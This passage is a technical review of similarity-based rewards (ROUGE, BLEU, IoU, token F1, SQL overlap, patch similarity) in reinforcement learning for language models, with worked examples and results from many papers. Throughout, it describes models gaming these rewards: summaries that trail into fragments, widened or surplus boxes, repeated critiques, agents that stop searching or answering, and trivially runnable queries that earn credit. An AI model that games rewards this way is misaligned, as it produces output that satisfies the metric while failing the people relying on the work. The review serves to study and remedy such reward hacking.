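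| Reply | Are the facts right? | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The ICAO code for SFO is not KSFO, and it has 4 runways. | No | 0.96 |
| The ICAO code for SFO is KLAX, and it has 3 runways. | No | 0.83 |
| The stored reply, then "Let me know if you need anything else." | Yes | 0.75 |
| SFO has 4 runways, and its ICAO code is KSFO. | Yes | 0.36 |
| KSFO, 4 | Yes | 0.29 |

The KLAX reply matches 10 of the reference's 12 words, but none of those 10 is what the user asked for. "KSFO, 4" contains only what the user asked for, but it scores 2 × 2/(2 + 12) ≈ 0.29 because it is so much shorter than the reference. If a GRPO group consisted of the KLAX reply and the last two in the table, the wrong KLAX reply would get an advantage of +1.40 and the two correct replies would get −0.54 and −0.86, so training would reinforce the wrong answer and discourage both correct ones.

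ROUGE-L does favour true statements when the wording is otherwise the same. If every rollout used the reference's sentence and changed only the facts, the one with the right facts would score 1 and the KLAX reply 0.83, and GRPO would turn that gap into a full-strength update. But in a 185-word answer that otherwise matches the reference, one wrong number lowers the score by only about 0.005.

F1 limits padding in the same way it limits surplus tool calls. An extra word raises the expected score only if its chance of extending the match is greater than half the current F1. But the formula ignores what the word means, so adding "not" to the stored reply lowers the score by 0.04, while adding a polite closing line lowers it by 0.25.

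BLEU, which researchers developed for evaluating machine translation, has similar problems. It combines the precision of word sequences of four lengths with a penalty for short outputs:

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\, e^{\,1-r/c}\right) \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $c$ and $r$ are the lengths of the output and the reference, and $p_n$ is the share of the output's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference. Repeating a sequence earns no extra credit beyond the number of times the reference contains it. If punctuation is ignored, the KLAX reply scores 0.55. The correct reply that mentions the runways first scores 0, because it has no four-word sequence in common with the reference. (Many implementations replace such zeros with small positive values.)

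### Training summarisers on ROUGE

Researchers trained summarisation and translation models directly on ROUGE and BLEU years before GRPO existed. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) used about 287,000 news articles with reference summaries. Supervised training teaches a model to predict the next word of the reference, which penalises valid summaries with different wording. During reinforcement learning, the model instead wrote two summaries of each article, one by random sampling and one by always choosing the most probable word. Training made the sampled summary more likely if it scored higher on ROUGE-L than the other summary, and less likely if it scored lower.

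For 100 test articles, they then had five people rate each summary from 1 to 10. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two texts share, in any order.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both combined | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The ROUGE-L reward produced the highest overlap scores and by far the least readable summaries. Relevance also fell, despite the higher scores. One summary, of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button, trailed off into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races" and then into single words. Its ROUGE-1 score was 50.00, compared with 41.58 for the supervised model's summary of the same article.

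These fragments may appear because adding a word can raise the expected score even when the word probably won't extend the match. At a ROUGE-L score of 0.39, the word needs only a bit more than about a 20% chance of extending it, and common words like "in" and "and" may well reach that. Rewarding ROUGE-2, which counts matching two-word sequences, led to summaries that almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

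Paulus and colleagues fixed the problem by minimising a weighted sum of the two training losses:

$$L = \gamma L_{\text{RL}} + (1-\gamma) L_{\text{supervised}}$$

They set $\gamma$ to 0.9984, but this mostly compensates for the different sizes of the two losses and doesn't mean that ROUGE dominated training. The combination kept a little over half of the gain in ROUGE-1. Its readability score was 0.28 points higher than that of supervised training alone, a difference small enough that it could be chance. Readability fell by more than 2.5 points under the pure ROUGE-L reward, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

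The supervised loss helps because it penalizes text that no reference writer would produce. In GRPO, the penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model has a similar effect if the earlier copy writes well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization* (2019) still warned of repetition and reduced fluency under a pure ROUGE reward. It proposed a reward based on BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words in context, so different words with similar meanings can match.

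### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) got much better results with modern models in *BLEUBERI*. They first tested how often BLEU agrees with people on 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. Other language models wrote the references.

| Rule for picking the better answer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Higher BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
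| Longer answer | 65.1% |
| Higher BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| Higher BLEU, five references by different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

BLEU with five references comes close to the reward models, which were trained on human preferences. (The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model, which would make the gap smaller.) However, the researchers removed every pair in which either answer was shorter than ten words, which excludes replies like "KSFO, 4", on which overlap measures do worst.

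The prompts came from a pool of 50,000 in the Tulu 3 data, most of them writing tasks. Training used the 5,000 on which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU. People wrote a little under half of the references in the pool, and language models wrote the rest. GRPO used BLEU as the reward, with eight rollouts per prompt. The scores below are averages over four instruction-following benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

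| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (for Llama, initial supervised training only) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with the 8B reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Supervised, one pass over the data | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

BLEU does about as well as the reward model on two of the three models, and it takes far less compute. A random reward raised the 7B model's score by only one point and lowered the 3B model's by more than four, so the gains from BLEU depend on what it measures. Still, supervised training on the same references for the same number of steps did better than training with BLEU on both Qwen models and about equally well on Llama. A developer who already has good references might do just as well by training the model to imitate them.

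The choice of prompts strongly affected the results. In a smaller experiment on the 7B model, training on the 1,000 prompts with the lowest initial BLEU gave an average of 45.3, compared with 40.7 for 1,000 random prompts. Prompts on which the model already had high BLEU gave 33.4, slightly below the untrained model. Low initial BLEU may often mean that the untrained model failed to answer the request. In one of the paper's examples, it responds to a request for headlines with a programming exercise that includes Korean text. BLEU is much better at identifying off-topic answers than at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

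Chang and colleagues also varied who wrote the references for those 1,000 hard prompts:

| References | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Tulu 3's own | 45.3 |
| Five sources together | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

Gemini was the highest-ranked of these models on Chatbot Arena, yet its references produced almost no improvement over the untrained model's 34.3, probably because they averaged 670 tokens while the training setup cut off answers at 512. The much weaker Llama model's references worked nearly as well as Claude's. The five-source set, which included both Gemini's and Tulu 3's references, scored within about a point of Tulu 3's alone. Using several references therefore seems to protect against a bad one, but doesn't necessarily beat using the best one.

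The trained models show little of the damage that Paulus and colleagues saw. The 7B model's repetition rate was 15.5% with BLEU, 13.2% with the reward model and 20.1% after one pass of supervised training. On an automatic check of factual claims, BLEU training scored higher than reward-model training on two of three question sets and about the same on the third. The check measures whether web search supports the claims in an answer, not whether the answer addresses the question.

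Two of the paper's co-authors also compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as the reward-model-trained one's in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. Because these figures include ties, the second may have preferred the reward-model-trained model's answer more often than the BLEU-trained one's. In the Chatbot Arena comparison, BLEU did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where equivalent answers can look very different.

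### ROUGE-L against a small trained scorer

A month later, Chang co-wrote a paper with a much less favourable result for overlap. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on about 29,500 prompts that call for long answers. They compared ROUGE-L and BERTScore with PrefBERT, their own 150-million-parameter scorer. They trained PrefBERT on 19,000 rated examples to predict an answer's quality rating from the answer and a reference, so it is a learned similarity reward. They also tested an ordinary reward model with 3 billion parameters, which uses no reference.

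| Reward for the 3B model | GPT-4 rating (1–5) | Human rating (1–5) | Words per answer | Repeated word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 | 4.69% |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 | 8.59% |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 | 4.55% |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 | 4.34% |
| Reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 | 4.18% |

GPT-4 rated the model lower after training on ROUGE-L. The drop was larger for the 1.5B model, whose rating fell from 3.21 to 2.62 with ROUGE-L but rose to 3.74 with PrefBERT. Four of the authors also rated responses to 150 prompts. Their ratings differed much less between models, and the ROUGE-L model scored slightly higher than the untrained one.

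However, those human ratings contain an error. PrefBERT's overall rating is 3.36, but its ratings on the three datasets range from 3.5 to 3.6, and an average cannot be lower than every value in it. If the dataset ratings are correct, PrefBERT's lead over ROUGE-L is larger than the overall ratings suggest.

The ROUGE-L model's repetition nearly doubled, but it barely gamed the reward, which rose by only 0.05 during training. Li and colleagues suspect that the signal was too weak for the model to learn much. Reward hacking was clearer with the ordinary reward model, which favoured length so strongly that the 3B model was writing up to the 1,024-token limit by step 60. GPT-4 rated these answers highly, but the human annotators disliked them. ROUGE-L did better on this one point because F1 gives a model little reason to write answers much longer than the references.

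Reference quality probably explains much of the difference from BLEUBERI's results. Some of Li and colleagues' references were casual Reddit answers, and others came from an older OpenAI model. Supervised training on them lowered the 3B model's GPT-4 rating from 3.59 to 2.59, whereas supervised training on the BLEUBERI references improved every model. Rewarding a model for resembling references is unlikely to help if training it to imitate them makes it worse. Li and colleagues also started with different models, which already followed instructions and so had less to gain from learning to answer at all.

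### Overlap that rises without quality

A model can score higher than another on overlap with correct references and still be less accurate. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) compares two GRPO rewards on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. One is BLEU against the correct answer. The other uses no reference and rewards the model for giving similar answers to different phrasings of a question. The BLEU-trained model had a higher ROUGE score (37.4, compared with 23.5), but a language model judged 52.0% of its answers correct, compared with 59.0% for the other model. The comparison doesn't include an untrained model, so it doesn't show whether BLEU lowered accuracy or raised it less than the other reward did.

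In translation, *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) found that a BLEU reward maximised BLEU but often worsened scores on learned measures of meaning. Rewarding one of those measures instead lowered BLEU, and combining the two rewards gave balanced results.

Combining ROUGE with another reward doesn't always help. *Shaping Explanations* (2025) trained models to write explanations and compared the models using Elo ratings. The model trained with ROUGE rated 40 points above the baseline, which corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons. A model trained with a reward based on similarity of meaning rated another 47 points higher, but adding ROUGE to that reward lowered the rating by 12 points. Training with a language model as the judge gave a lower rating than training with ROUGE, and results varied more between runs.

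The most direct account of gaming from 2026 is *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, which describes training a judge model whose reward depended partly on how closely its critiques matched those written by people. When the reward measured recall, the model wrote more and more critiques, which raised its reward but hurt its benchmark results. The researchers then switched to F1. Late in a long training run, the model began repeating identical critiques, and the similarity reward rose while the reward for correct final judgments fell.

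F1 should have penalised those repeats, so the scorer, a language model, presumably counted each copy as a new match. The researchers' fix was to instruct the scorer to check for repeated arguments first. BLEU avoids the equivalent problem by limiting the credit for repeated word sequences.

Some developers now add such safeguards from the start. *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) uses SARI, a measure of which words a simplified sentence keeps, adds and deletes. The paper calls this choice necessary because Catalan has no measure that works without references. Since much of a simplified sentence usually matches the original, a model could score fairly well by copying. The reward therefore subtracts 0.5 for an exact copy of the source, unless the reference is also a copy, and it also penalizes excessive length.

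### Narrow formats and short answers

Overlap is more informative when there are few good ways to say the same thing. Radiologists describe chest X-rays in fairly standard phrases, so different wording is more likely to mean a different finding. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared several rewards for training a model to write such reports with GRPO. Training on GLEU, a relative of BLEU that takes the lower of precision and recall over word sequences, improved every measure of report quality, including the clinical ones. RadGraph F1 compares the medical findings in two reports, which is closer to what doctors care about, but it was easier to game than GLEU. Training on it improved only its own score, and the model's reports became very short.

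*REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, 2026) also used BLEU as a reward, for generating chest X-ray reports. On the larger of its two datasets, it improved on earlier methods by a relative 5.1% in BLEU and 12.8% in RadGraph F1. The system also includes a disease classifier and two stages of supervised training, so these gains don't isolate the effect of the reward. After each pass through the data, the system evaluates the model on held-out reports with several text measures and RadGraph F1, and it periodically returns the model to the best version so far. This safeguard, which suits any overlap reward, makes it less likely that updates will be kept if they raise BLEU but harm the other measures.

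Even when texts use standard phrasing, a factually wrong one can get a high ROUGE score. "There is no pleural effusion" and "There is a pleural effusion" have opposite meanings but a ROUGE-L score of 0.80.

Answers of a few words are another narrow format, but standard BLEU handles them badly. A two-word answer contains no three-word or four-word sequences, so even an exact match can't get full credit. Su and colleagues fixed this for their question-answering agents by using only the sequence lengths that fit in the output:

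$$N = \min(4, c) \qquad \text{BLEU}_{\text{short}} = \min\left(1,\, e^{\,1-r/c}\right) \cdot \left(\prod_{n=1}^{N} p_n\right)^{1/N}$$

The change solves the problem for exact matches, but partial credit remains erratic. If the reference is "Barack Obama", an identical answer now scores 1. "Obama" alone scores 0.37, because the word matches but the answer is half the reference's length. "Barack Hussein Obama" scores 0 under the printed formula, because neither of its two-word sequences appears in the reference.

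In one set of experiments, the share of exactly correct answers from a 3B model rose from 33.9% with a binary reward to 34.8% with a reward that included BLEU. For a 7B model, it rose from 38.6% to 39.0%. The new reward also gave credit for parseable tool calls and correct formatting, so it is unknown how much BLEU contributed to these small gains.

Su and colleagues write that models exploit word-overlap rewards for long answers, though they don't measure how often. They therefore have a language model first judge whether the answer is factually grounded, and only an answer that passes can earn credit for BLEU. Under this rule, "KSFO, 4" would earn the judge's credit and almost nothing for BLEU. The KLAX reply would earn neither if the judge notices the wrong code.

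## Do boxes, short answers, queries and code patches show the same failures?

Developers also use similarity rewards to train models that locate things in images, answer factual questions in a few words, query databases and repair software. These rewards measure shared area, words, table columns and characters, respectively. Some of them give credit for extra output, as recall did in tool use, and all of them can give credit for an output that resembles the reference but doesn't work. The damage to training varies a lot. The worked examples below are invented unless they cite a source.

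### Boxes on a screen

An agent that operates a computer has to find a button before it can click it. In this task, known as GUI grounding (GUI stands for graphical user interface), the model sees a screenshot and a description such as "the Save button", and outputs the corners of a rectangle around the target. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G1*, compared two rewards for it. The hit reward is 1 if the centre of the predicted box lies inside the true box, and 0 otherwise. The IoU reward uses areas where the tool-call version uses counts:

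$$R_{\text{IoU}} = \frac{\text{area}(B_{\text{pred}} \cap B_{\text{true}})}{\text{area}(B_{\text{pred}} \cup B_{\text{true}})}$$

When a 3-billion-parameter model was trained with the hit reward, more of its boxes had their centre on the target, but the boxes shrank and their IoU fell later in training. Training with the IoU reward raised IoU and made the boxes larger, but fewer of them had their centre on the target.

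Suppose the button is 100 pixels wide and 40 high on a 1920 by 1080 screen. The column for edges shows a third reward that Zhou and colleagues added as a remedy.

| Predicted box | Hit | IoU | Edges | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the button | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.38 |
| 10 by 4 pixels, at the button's centre | 1 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.12 |
| Right size, but 60 pixels too far right | 0 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.19 |
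| The same misplaced box, widened around its centre until it covers the button | 0 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.24 |

The last two rows suggest why an IoU reward favours large boxes. A model that has misjudged the button's position can nearly double its reward by widening the box, even though a click at the centre would still miss. IoU also penalises a box for being too small more than for being too large. A well-centred box that is 20% too large in both dimensions has an IoU of 0.69, and one 20% too small has 0.64.

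The hit reward doesn't depend on box size, so it doesn't directly encourage shrinking. Zhou and colleagues think that the smaller boxes in a group tend to capture the core of the target better, so GRPO reinforces them. They call both trends reward hacking, but the label fits the IoU reward better. If the agent clicks the centre of the box, a small box does no harm, and the hit reward made the model better at placing that centre.

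The edge reward depends on how far each of the box's four edges is from where it should be. If $e_i$ is that distance as a fraction of the screen's width or height, the reward and the full sum are

$$R_{\text{edges}} = \frac{4}{\sum_{i=1}^{4} \frac{1}{1-e_i}} \qquad R = R_{\text{hit}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{IoU}} + 0.125\,R_{\text{edges}}$$

Adding the edge reward improved both accuracy and IoU beyond what the other two rewards achieved together. It works only as a supplement, because a button is tiny compared with a screen, and a box of the right size that misses the button completely, 120 pixels to the side, still scores 0.97. A model trained on the edge reward alone also failed to produce output in the correct format. When the three rewards are combined, their weights ensure that every hit scores higher than every miss, which can earn at most 0.375. The finished model placed 90.3% of its boxes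 correctly on the ScreenSpot benchmark, compared with 87.5% for an earlier model trained on hits and IoU. But Zhou and colleagues also removed the reasoning step and gave hard examples more weight, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the edge reward.

Partial credit may not matter much for this task. The *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) found that graded rewards performed about as well as a simple check of whether the point lies in the box, and its developers kept the simple check.

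That check also makes errors, because a click outside the box can work and a click inside it can fail. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) compared it with a reward for what the click actually does, training with three random seeds on pages from Gitea, a web application for hosting code. The average difference in results between the two rewards was at most 0.23 points on each of four test sets, while single runs showed effects of up to 1.42 points that reversed with another seed. The paper concludes that the box check's errors act as noise that averages out. A scoring error can therefore repeat every time a prompt comes up and still do little harm, provided that the errors on different prompts don't all reward the same behaviour. IoU's errors don't meet that condition because they consistently favour wide boxes.

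### Lists of objects in a photograph

A model that has to find every object in a picture can also game the reward through the number of boxes it returns. In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a 3-billion-parameter model photographs and lists of things to find. Each list included one to three descriptions that didn't apply to the picture. The model had to return a labelled box for each object it found.

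They first used standard detection scores as rewards. Average precision ranks the boxes for one category by confidence and summarises their precision as recall rises. AP50 counts a box as correct if its IoU with a true box is at least 0.5, and mAP averages over categories and stricter IoU thresholds.

Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a cat, and the list of categories also includes a bicycle and an umbrella. A model that boxes the dog and the cat correctly gets an mAP of 1. It still gets 1 if it adds boxes for a bicycle and an umbrella, because the official scoring program leaves out any category that doesn't occur in the image. Extra boxes for the dog don't lower average precision either if they come after all the correct ones. The model can therefore name everything on the list without lowering its score, and doing so raises its expected score whenever it is unsure which categories are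 present.

The models learned to do this. Their outputs became much longer during training, especially with the AP50 reward and no penalty for drift. Shen and colleagues then multiplied the reward by a factor that depends on the number of boxes in the reference, $L_{\text{true}}$, and in the output, $L_{\text{pred}}$:

$$R = \min\left(1,\, \frac{L_{\text{true}}}{L_{\text{pred}}}\right) \cdot \text{mAP}$$

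The output with boxes for all four items would now score 0.5. In the next table, COCO is a large collection of everyday photographs, and OVDEval tests detection from more difficult descriptions.

| Training | COCO mAP | COCO precision | COCO recall | OVDEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 56.06 | 33.79 | 25.46 |
| Supervised | 18.5 | 53.15 | 39.40 | 26.50 |
| AP50 reward | 11.4 | 45.33 | 31.85 | 21.46 |
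| mAP reward | 11.8 | 46.02 | 33.34 | 21.68 |
| mAP with the length factor | 21.1 | 67.34 | 43.84 | 31.01 |

(The paper's text gives 57.57 for the precision in the last row, which would make that gain much smaller.)

Training with mAP as the reward lowered mAP on the test. The reward is computed on one image at a time and doesn't penalize boxes for categories absent from that image. The test computes mAP over the whole collection, where every category occurs somewhere, so the same surplus boxes count as errors. These boxes also didn't improve recall on the test, whereas the chemistry agent trained on recall found nearly every reference tool.

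If an output contains every true box plus some surplus ones, the length factor equals precision, so the remedy resembles the switch from recall to F1 in tool use. The factor is looser when the model has found only some of the objects. If a photograph shows five people and the model is sure of two, it can add three guesses without triggering the length penalty. Shen and colleagues observe that the penalty makes models more cautious. The 7-billion-parameter model's precision rose from 54.73 to 74.46, while its recall rose only from 33.36 to 41.20.

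Plain IoU worked well when the task was to find a single object. Shen and colleagues used it to train a model on descriptions of objects in photographs, then tested it on LISA-Grounding, where finding the object takes some reasoning. Accuracy rose from 56.51% to 63.14%, while supervised training on the same data lowered it to 54.82%. IoU probably did better here than on screens because the task in a photograph is to cover the object, whereas a computer agent only needs to click somewhere inside its target.

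### Short answers

Agents that answer factual questions by searching often train on token F1, which measures the word overlap between the answer and the reference, ignoring word order. *DeepResearcher* (2025) uses this score directly and gives −1 for an output in the wrong format. The usual alternative is exact match, which is 1 if the two texts are identical after minor clean-up, such as removing punctuation, and 0 otherwise.

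If the question is when Apollo 11 landed on the Moon and the reference is "July 20, 1969", the scores are:

| Answer | Is it right? | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July 1969 | Yes | 0 | 1.00 |
| It was on July 20, 1969 | Yes | 0 | 0.67 |
| July 21, 1969 | No | 0 | 0.67 |
| 1969 | Incomplete | 0 | 0.50 |

Token F1 ignores word order, so unlike ROUGE-L it gives "20 July 1969" full credit. But it can still give an answer with the wrong day the same score as one with a few harmless extra words.

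In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this partial credit trains better agents. They trained Qwen2.5 models to search Wikipedia, using PPO instead of GRPO, and evaluated them on seven question sets.

| Reward | 7B, exact match | 7B, F1 | 3B, exact match | 3B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 39.1 | 47.1 | 28.8 | 35.0 |
| Exact match | 42.2 | 49.6 | 29.7 | 35.2 |
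| Token F1 with penalties | 42.9 | 52.5 | 32.1 | 40.0 |

Models trained on exact match got higher F1 scores than models trained on F1. Answers were about 18% longer with the F1 reward early in training, but the main problem came later, when the share of questions the F1-trained model answered dropped sharply. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed fairly stable.

Xu and colleagues explain that a missing answer gets the same zero as a wrong one, so the model loses no reward by not answering. This can't be the whole explanation, because it applies even more strongly to exact match. With token F1, a wrong answer often earns partial credit, as "July 21, 1969" does, so the model loses more reward by leaving out an answer than it would with exact match. The shared zero may explain why the model didn't recover once it had started to leave out answers, but not why this happened with F1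 in particular. The run may also have been unlucky.

Their remedy subtracts 0.1 if the model never searches and another 0.1 if it never answers:

$$R = F_1 - 0.1\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{no search}] - 0.1\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{no answer}]$$

This stopped the collapse, and the F1-trained models overtook those trained on exact match. But no run combined exact match with the same penalties, so the gain may come from the penalties alone.

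Other search agents have collapsed when trained without partial credit. *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (2026) reimplemented a well-known recipe that rewards only exact match, and at the end of training none of the model's 3,531 test outputs had a valid format. In *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026), a model rewarded for its final answer stopped searching but kept answering. Between training steps 300 and 400, the share of runs without a search rose from 0.5% to 100%, and 99.3% of runs ended with an answer. Exact-match accuracy fell from 26.0% to 21.8%. These cases suggest that the general problem is rewarding only the end of a long process.

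*R1-Searcher* (2025) found the opposite. Its F1 reward gave better final results than exact match or a looser rule that accepts any answer containing the reference. But the comparison also changed the reward scale, because a wrong answer got −1 under both matching rules and at least 0 under F1. Together, the experiments don't settle which measure is better for search agents.

*SAAS* (2026) combines token F1 with a charge for unnecessary searches, and applies the charge only if the answer is fully correct:

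$$R = F_1 + \mathbb{1}[F_1 = 1]\cdot R_{\text{search}}, \qquad R_{\text{search}} \le 0$$

The gate prevents the model from earning reward by searching less and getting the answer wrong. But because it gates a penalty rather than a bonus, a correct answer can score less than a near miss. If each unnecessary search reduced the reward by 0.1, a correct date found with four unnecessary searches would earn 0.6, while the date that is off by a day would earn 0.67 regardless of the number of searches.

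### Database queries

A text-to-SQL model translates a question into SQL, the standard database query language. A program can run the query and compare its result with that of a reference query, so a similarity reward is optional. *Reasoning-SQL* (Pourreza, Talaei and colleagues, 2025) still adds four partial rewards, because a model that rarely gets a query right learns little from execution alone. They cover the tables and columns the query uses, its short word sequences, its syntax, and a score from another language model. *Progress-SQL* (2026) describes the table-and-column reward and the word-sequence reward as Jaccard similarities, another name for IoU. *Reasoning-Table* (2025) uses a similar reward, the IoU of the sets of two-word sequences in the output and the reference.

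*Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead rewarded only correct execution, to avoid "brittle intermediate supervision".

To see what each approach rewards, suppose the question is how many students are female, and the reference query is `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM students WHERE gender = 'F'`. For the scores below, queries are split into words at spaces.

| Query | Execution | Tables and columns | Two-word sequences |
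|---|---|---|---|
| The reference with `'M'` in place of `'F'` | 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| `SELECT COUNT(CASE WHEN gender = 'F' THEN 1 END) FROM students` | 1 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM students JOIN courses ON students.course_id = courses.id WHERE gender = 'F'` | 1 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

The query that counts the wrong students scores highest on both overlap measures. The query with `CASE` always returns the right number but shares few word sequences with the reference. The last query needlessly joins a table of courses but returns the right number if every student has exactly one course.

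Execution-based rewards can also be wrong. If the database happens to contain as many male students as female ones, the `'M'` query gets full reward. A query with `'Female'` where the database stores `'F'` gets 0, the same as a nonsensical query.

Combining the rewards can limit the damage from overlap. *Reward Blindness* (Muraleedharan Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward in *Reasoning-SQL* as a weighted sum of execution and the four partial rewards. If every term runs from 0 to 1 and execution has more weight than the other four together, no query with a wrong result can outscore one with the right result. Overlap then matters most in groups where execution gives every query the same score. In a group of failures, it pushes the model toward the `'M'` query. In a group of successes, execution alone would produce no gradient, but overlap still favours the reference's wording.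 If such a group contained only the reference query and the `CASE` query, GRPO would push the model away from the `CASE` query at full strength, even though it is correct.

Overlap also catches something that execution misses. The needless join in the last row costs nothing under execution, but lowers the score for tables and columns to 0.40. Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues study errors of this kind. They define a reward's sensitivity to an error as the difference it makes to the average reward:

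$$\text{RES}(R, e) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{error } e \text{ present}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{error } e \text{ absent}]\,\big|$$

If this is zero, queries with the error get the same advantage on average as queries without it, so training does not tend to remove the error.

In one simulation, 20% of queries contained a join error at the start of training. When join errors never changed the result, the rate was still 20% after 2,000 steps of training on execution, while errors in filter conditions (such as `'M'` for `'F'`) fell from 30% to 0.4%. When 30% of join errors did change the result, training on execution had reduced the rate to 5.4% by step 500, and adding an error detector to the reward had reduced it to 2.1%. With a detector that raised false alarms on 20% of sound queries and missed 10% of errors, the rate was 3.3%.

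The simulation adjusts two error probabilities and doesn't train a language model, so it confirms the arithmetic more than it predicts the results of real training. Some invisible errors also aren't worth removing. For example, the needless join slows the query and may break it if someone reorganises the database, but the user still gets the right number.

Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues also say that word-sequence overlap can barely distinguish right joins from wrong ones. That is true when the two differ by a word or two, but less true of needless joins, which add several words and a table.

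Partial credit for SQL can depend on whether a query runs instead of how closely its text matches a reference. *TRUST-SQL* (2026) gives 1 for the right result, 0.2 for a query that runs but returns something else, and 0 for one that fails. `SELECT 1` would earn 0.2 because it runs on any database, even though it doesn't answer the question. In a group of four where the other three queries fail to run, it would get an advantage of +1.73, the same as a correct query would get in its place. *TRUST-SQL* has a separate reward for identifying the right tables and columns, which should reduce the incentive to write such queries.

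A finer option is to score how much of the correct result the query returned. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes rewards that use precision, recall and the size of the result to give near-correct queries partial credit. *Think2SQL* reports that a graded reward guided by execution clearly beat both binary signals and earlier SQL rewards on Qwen3 models. This kind of reward gives the `CASE` query full credit because its wording doesn't affect the score. The `'M'` query could still earn credit by coincidence. On a question that asks for a list of names, this would happen only if a man and a woman had the same name.

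### Code patches

Running code is more expensive than running a query. To test a fix for a real software project, a developer needs a working copy of the project, all the libraries it depends on, and tests that cover the bug. Comparing the fix with the one that the project's programmers wrote takes only text. A common measure is

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2M}{a+b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the lengths of the two patches in characters and $M$ is the number of characters in matching stretches.

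Suppose a program should send a warning when a count reaches a limit, but sends it only when the count exceeds the limit. The correct patch changes the condition to `if count >= limit:`. A patch with `if count <= limit:` differs by one character and scores 0.94, though it behaves correctly only when the count equals the limit. The patch `if not count < limit:` behaves the same as the correct patch for ordinary numbers but scores 0.82. Patches usually include unchanged lines around the edit, which are easy to copy and raise every score. In a patch of 400 characters, one wrong character leaves the similarity above 0.99.

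A patch can closely resemble the reference and still fail, because a program depends on all its parts. If a patch renames a function in only four of the five places that use it, it may break a program that used to run, but a similarity reward still gives it about four fifths of the credit. A working patch can also look nothing like the reference, because programmers can often fix the same bug in a different function or file. The reward then discourages the model from exploring such fixes.

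Even so, this reward has worked. Researchers trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to fix real software issues and compared the similarity reward with one that rewarded only exact copies of the true patch. When given the files that needed changing, the model trained with the similarity reward fixed 34.8% of the issues, compared with 29.0% for the model trained with the exact-match reward. Formatting explains little of this gap, since 95.6% and 94.2% of their outputs, respectively, were in the correct format.

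The exact-copy reward is a weak baseline for similarity. Real patches vary so much that this reward was still close to zero on average at the end of training, so most groups can't have given the model any signal. The result is good evidence that partial credit beats a binary reward the model almost never earns, but it doesn't show whether similarity beats running the tests, which many more patches could pass.

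Together AI, a cloud computing company, used tests to reward its software agent. A patch earns 1 if it passes a selected sample of tests within five minutes. The sample includes tests that the original program already passed, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks something else can fail. *SWE-RM* argues that test feedback is sparse and can't rank two patches that both pass or both fail. It proposes a learned scorer that doesn't run the code. It also reports that two scorers that were almost equally good at picking the best of several finished solutions gave very different results when used as rewards. This warning applies to any similarity measure, so a developer can't validate one for patches just by checking that it usually ranks working patches above broken ones.

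### Surplus output and empty resemblance

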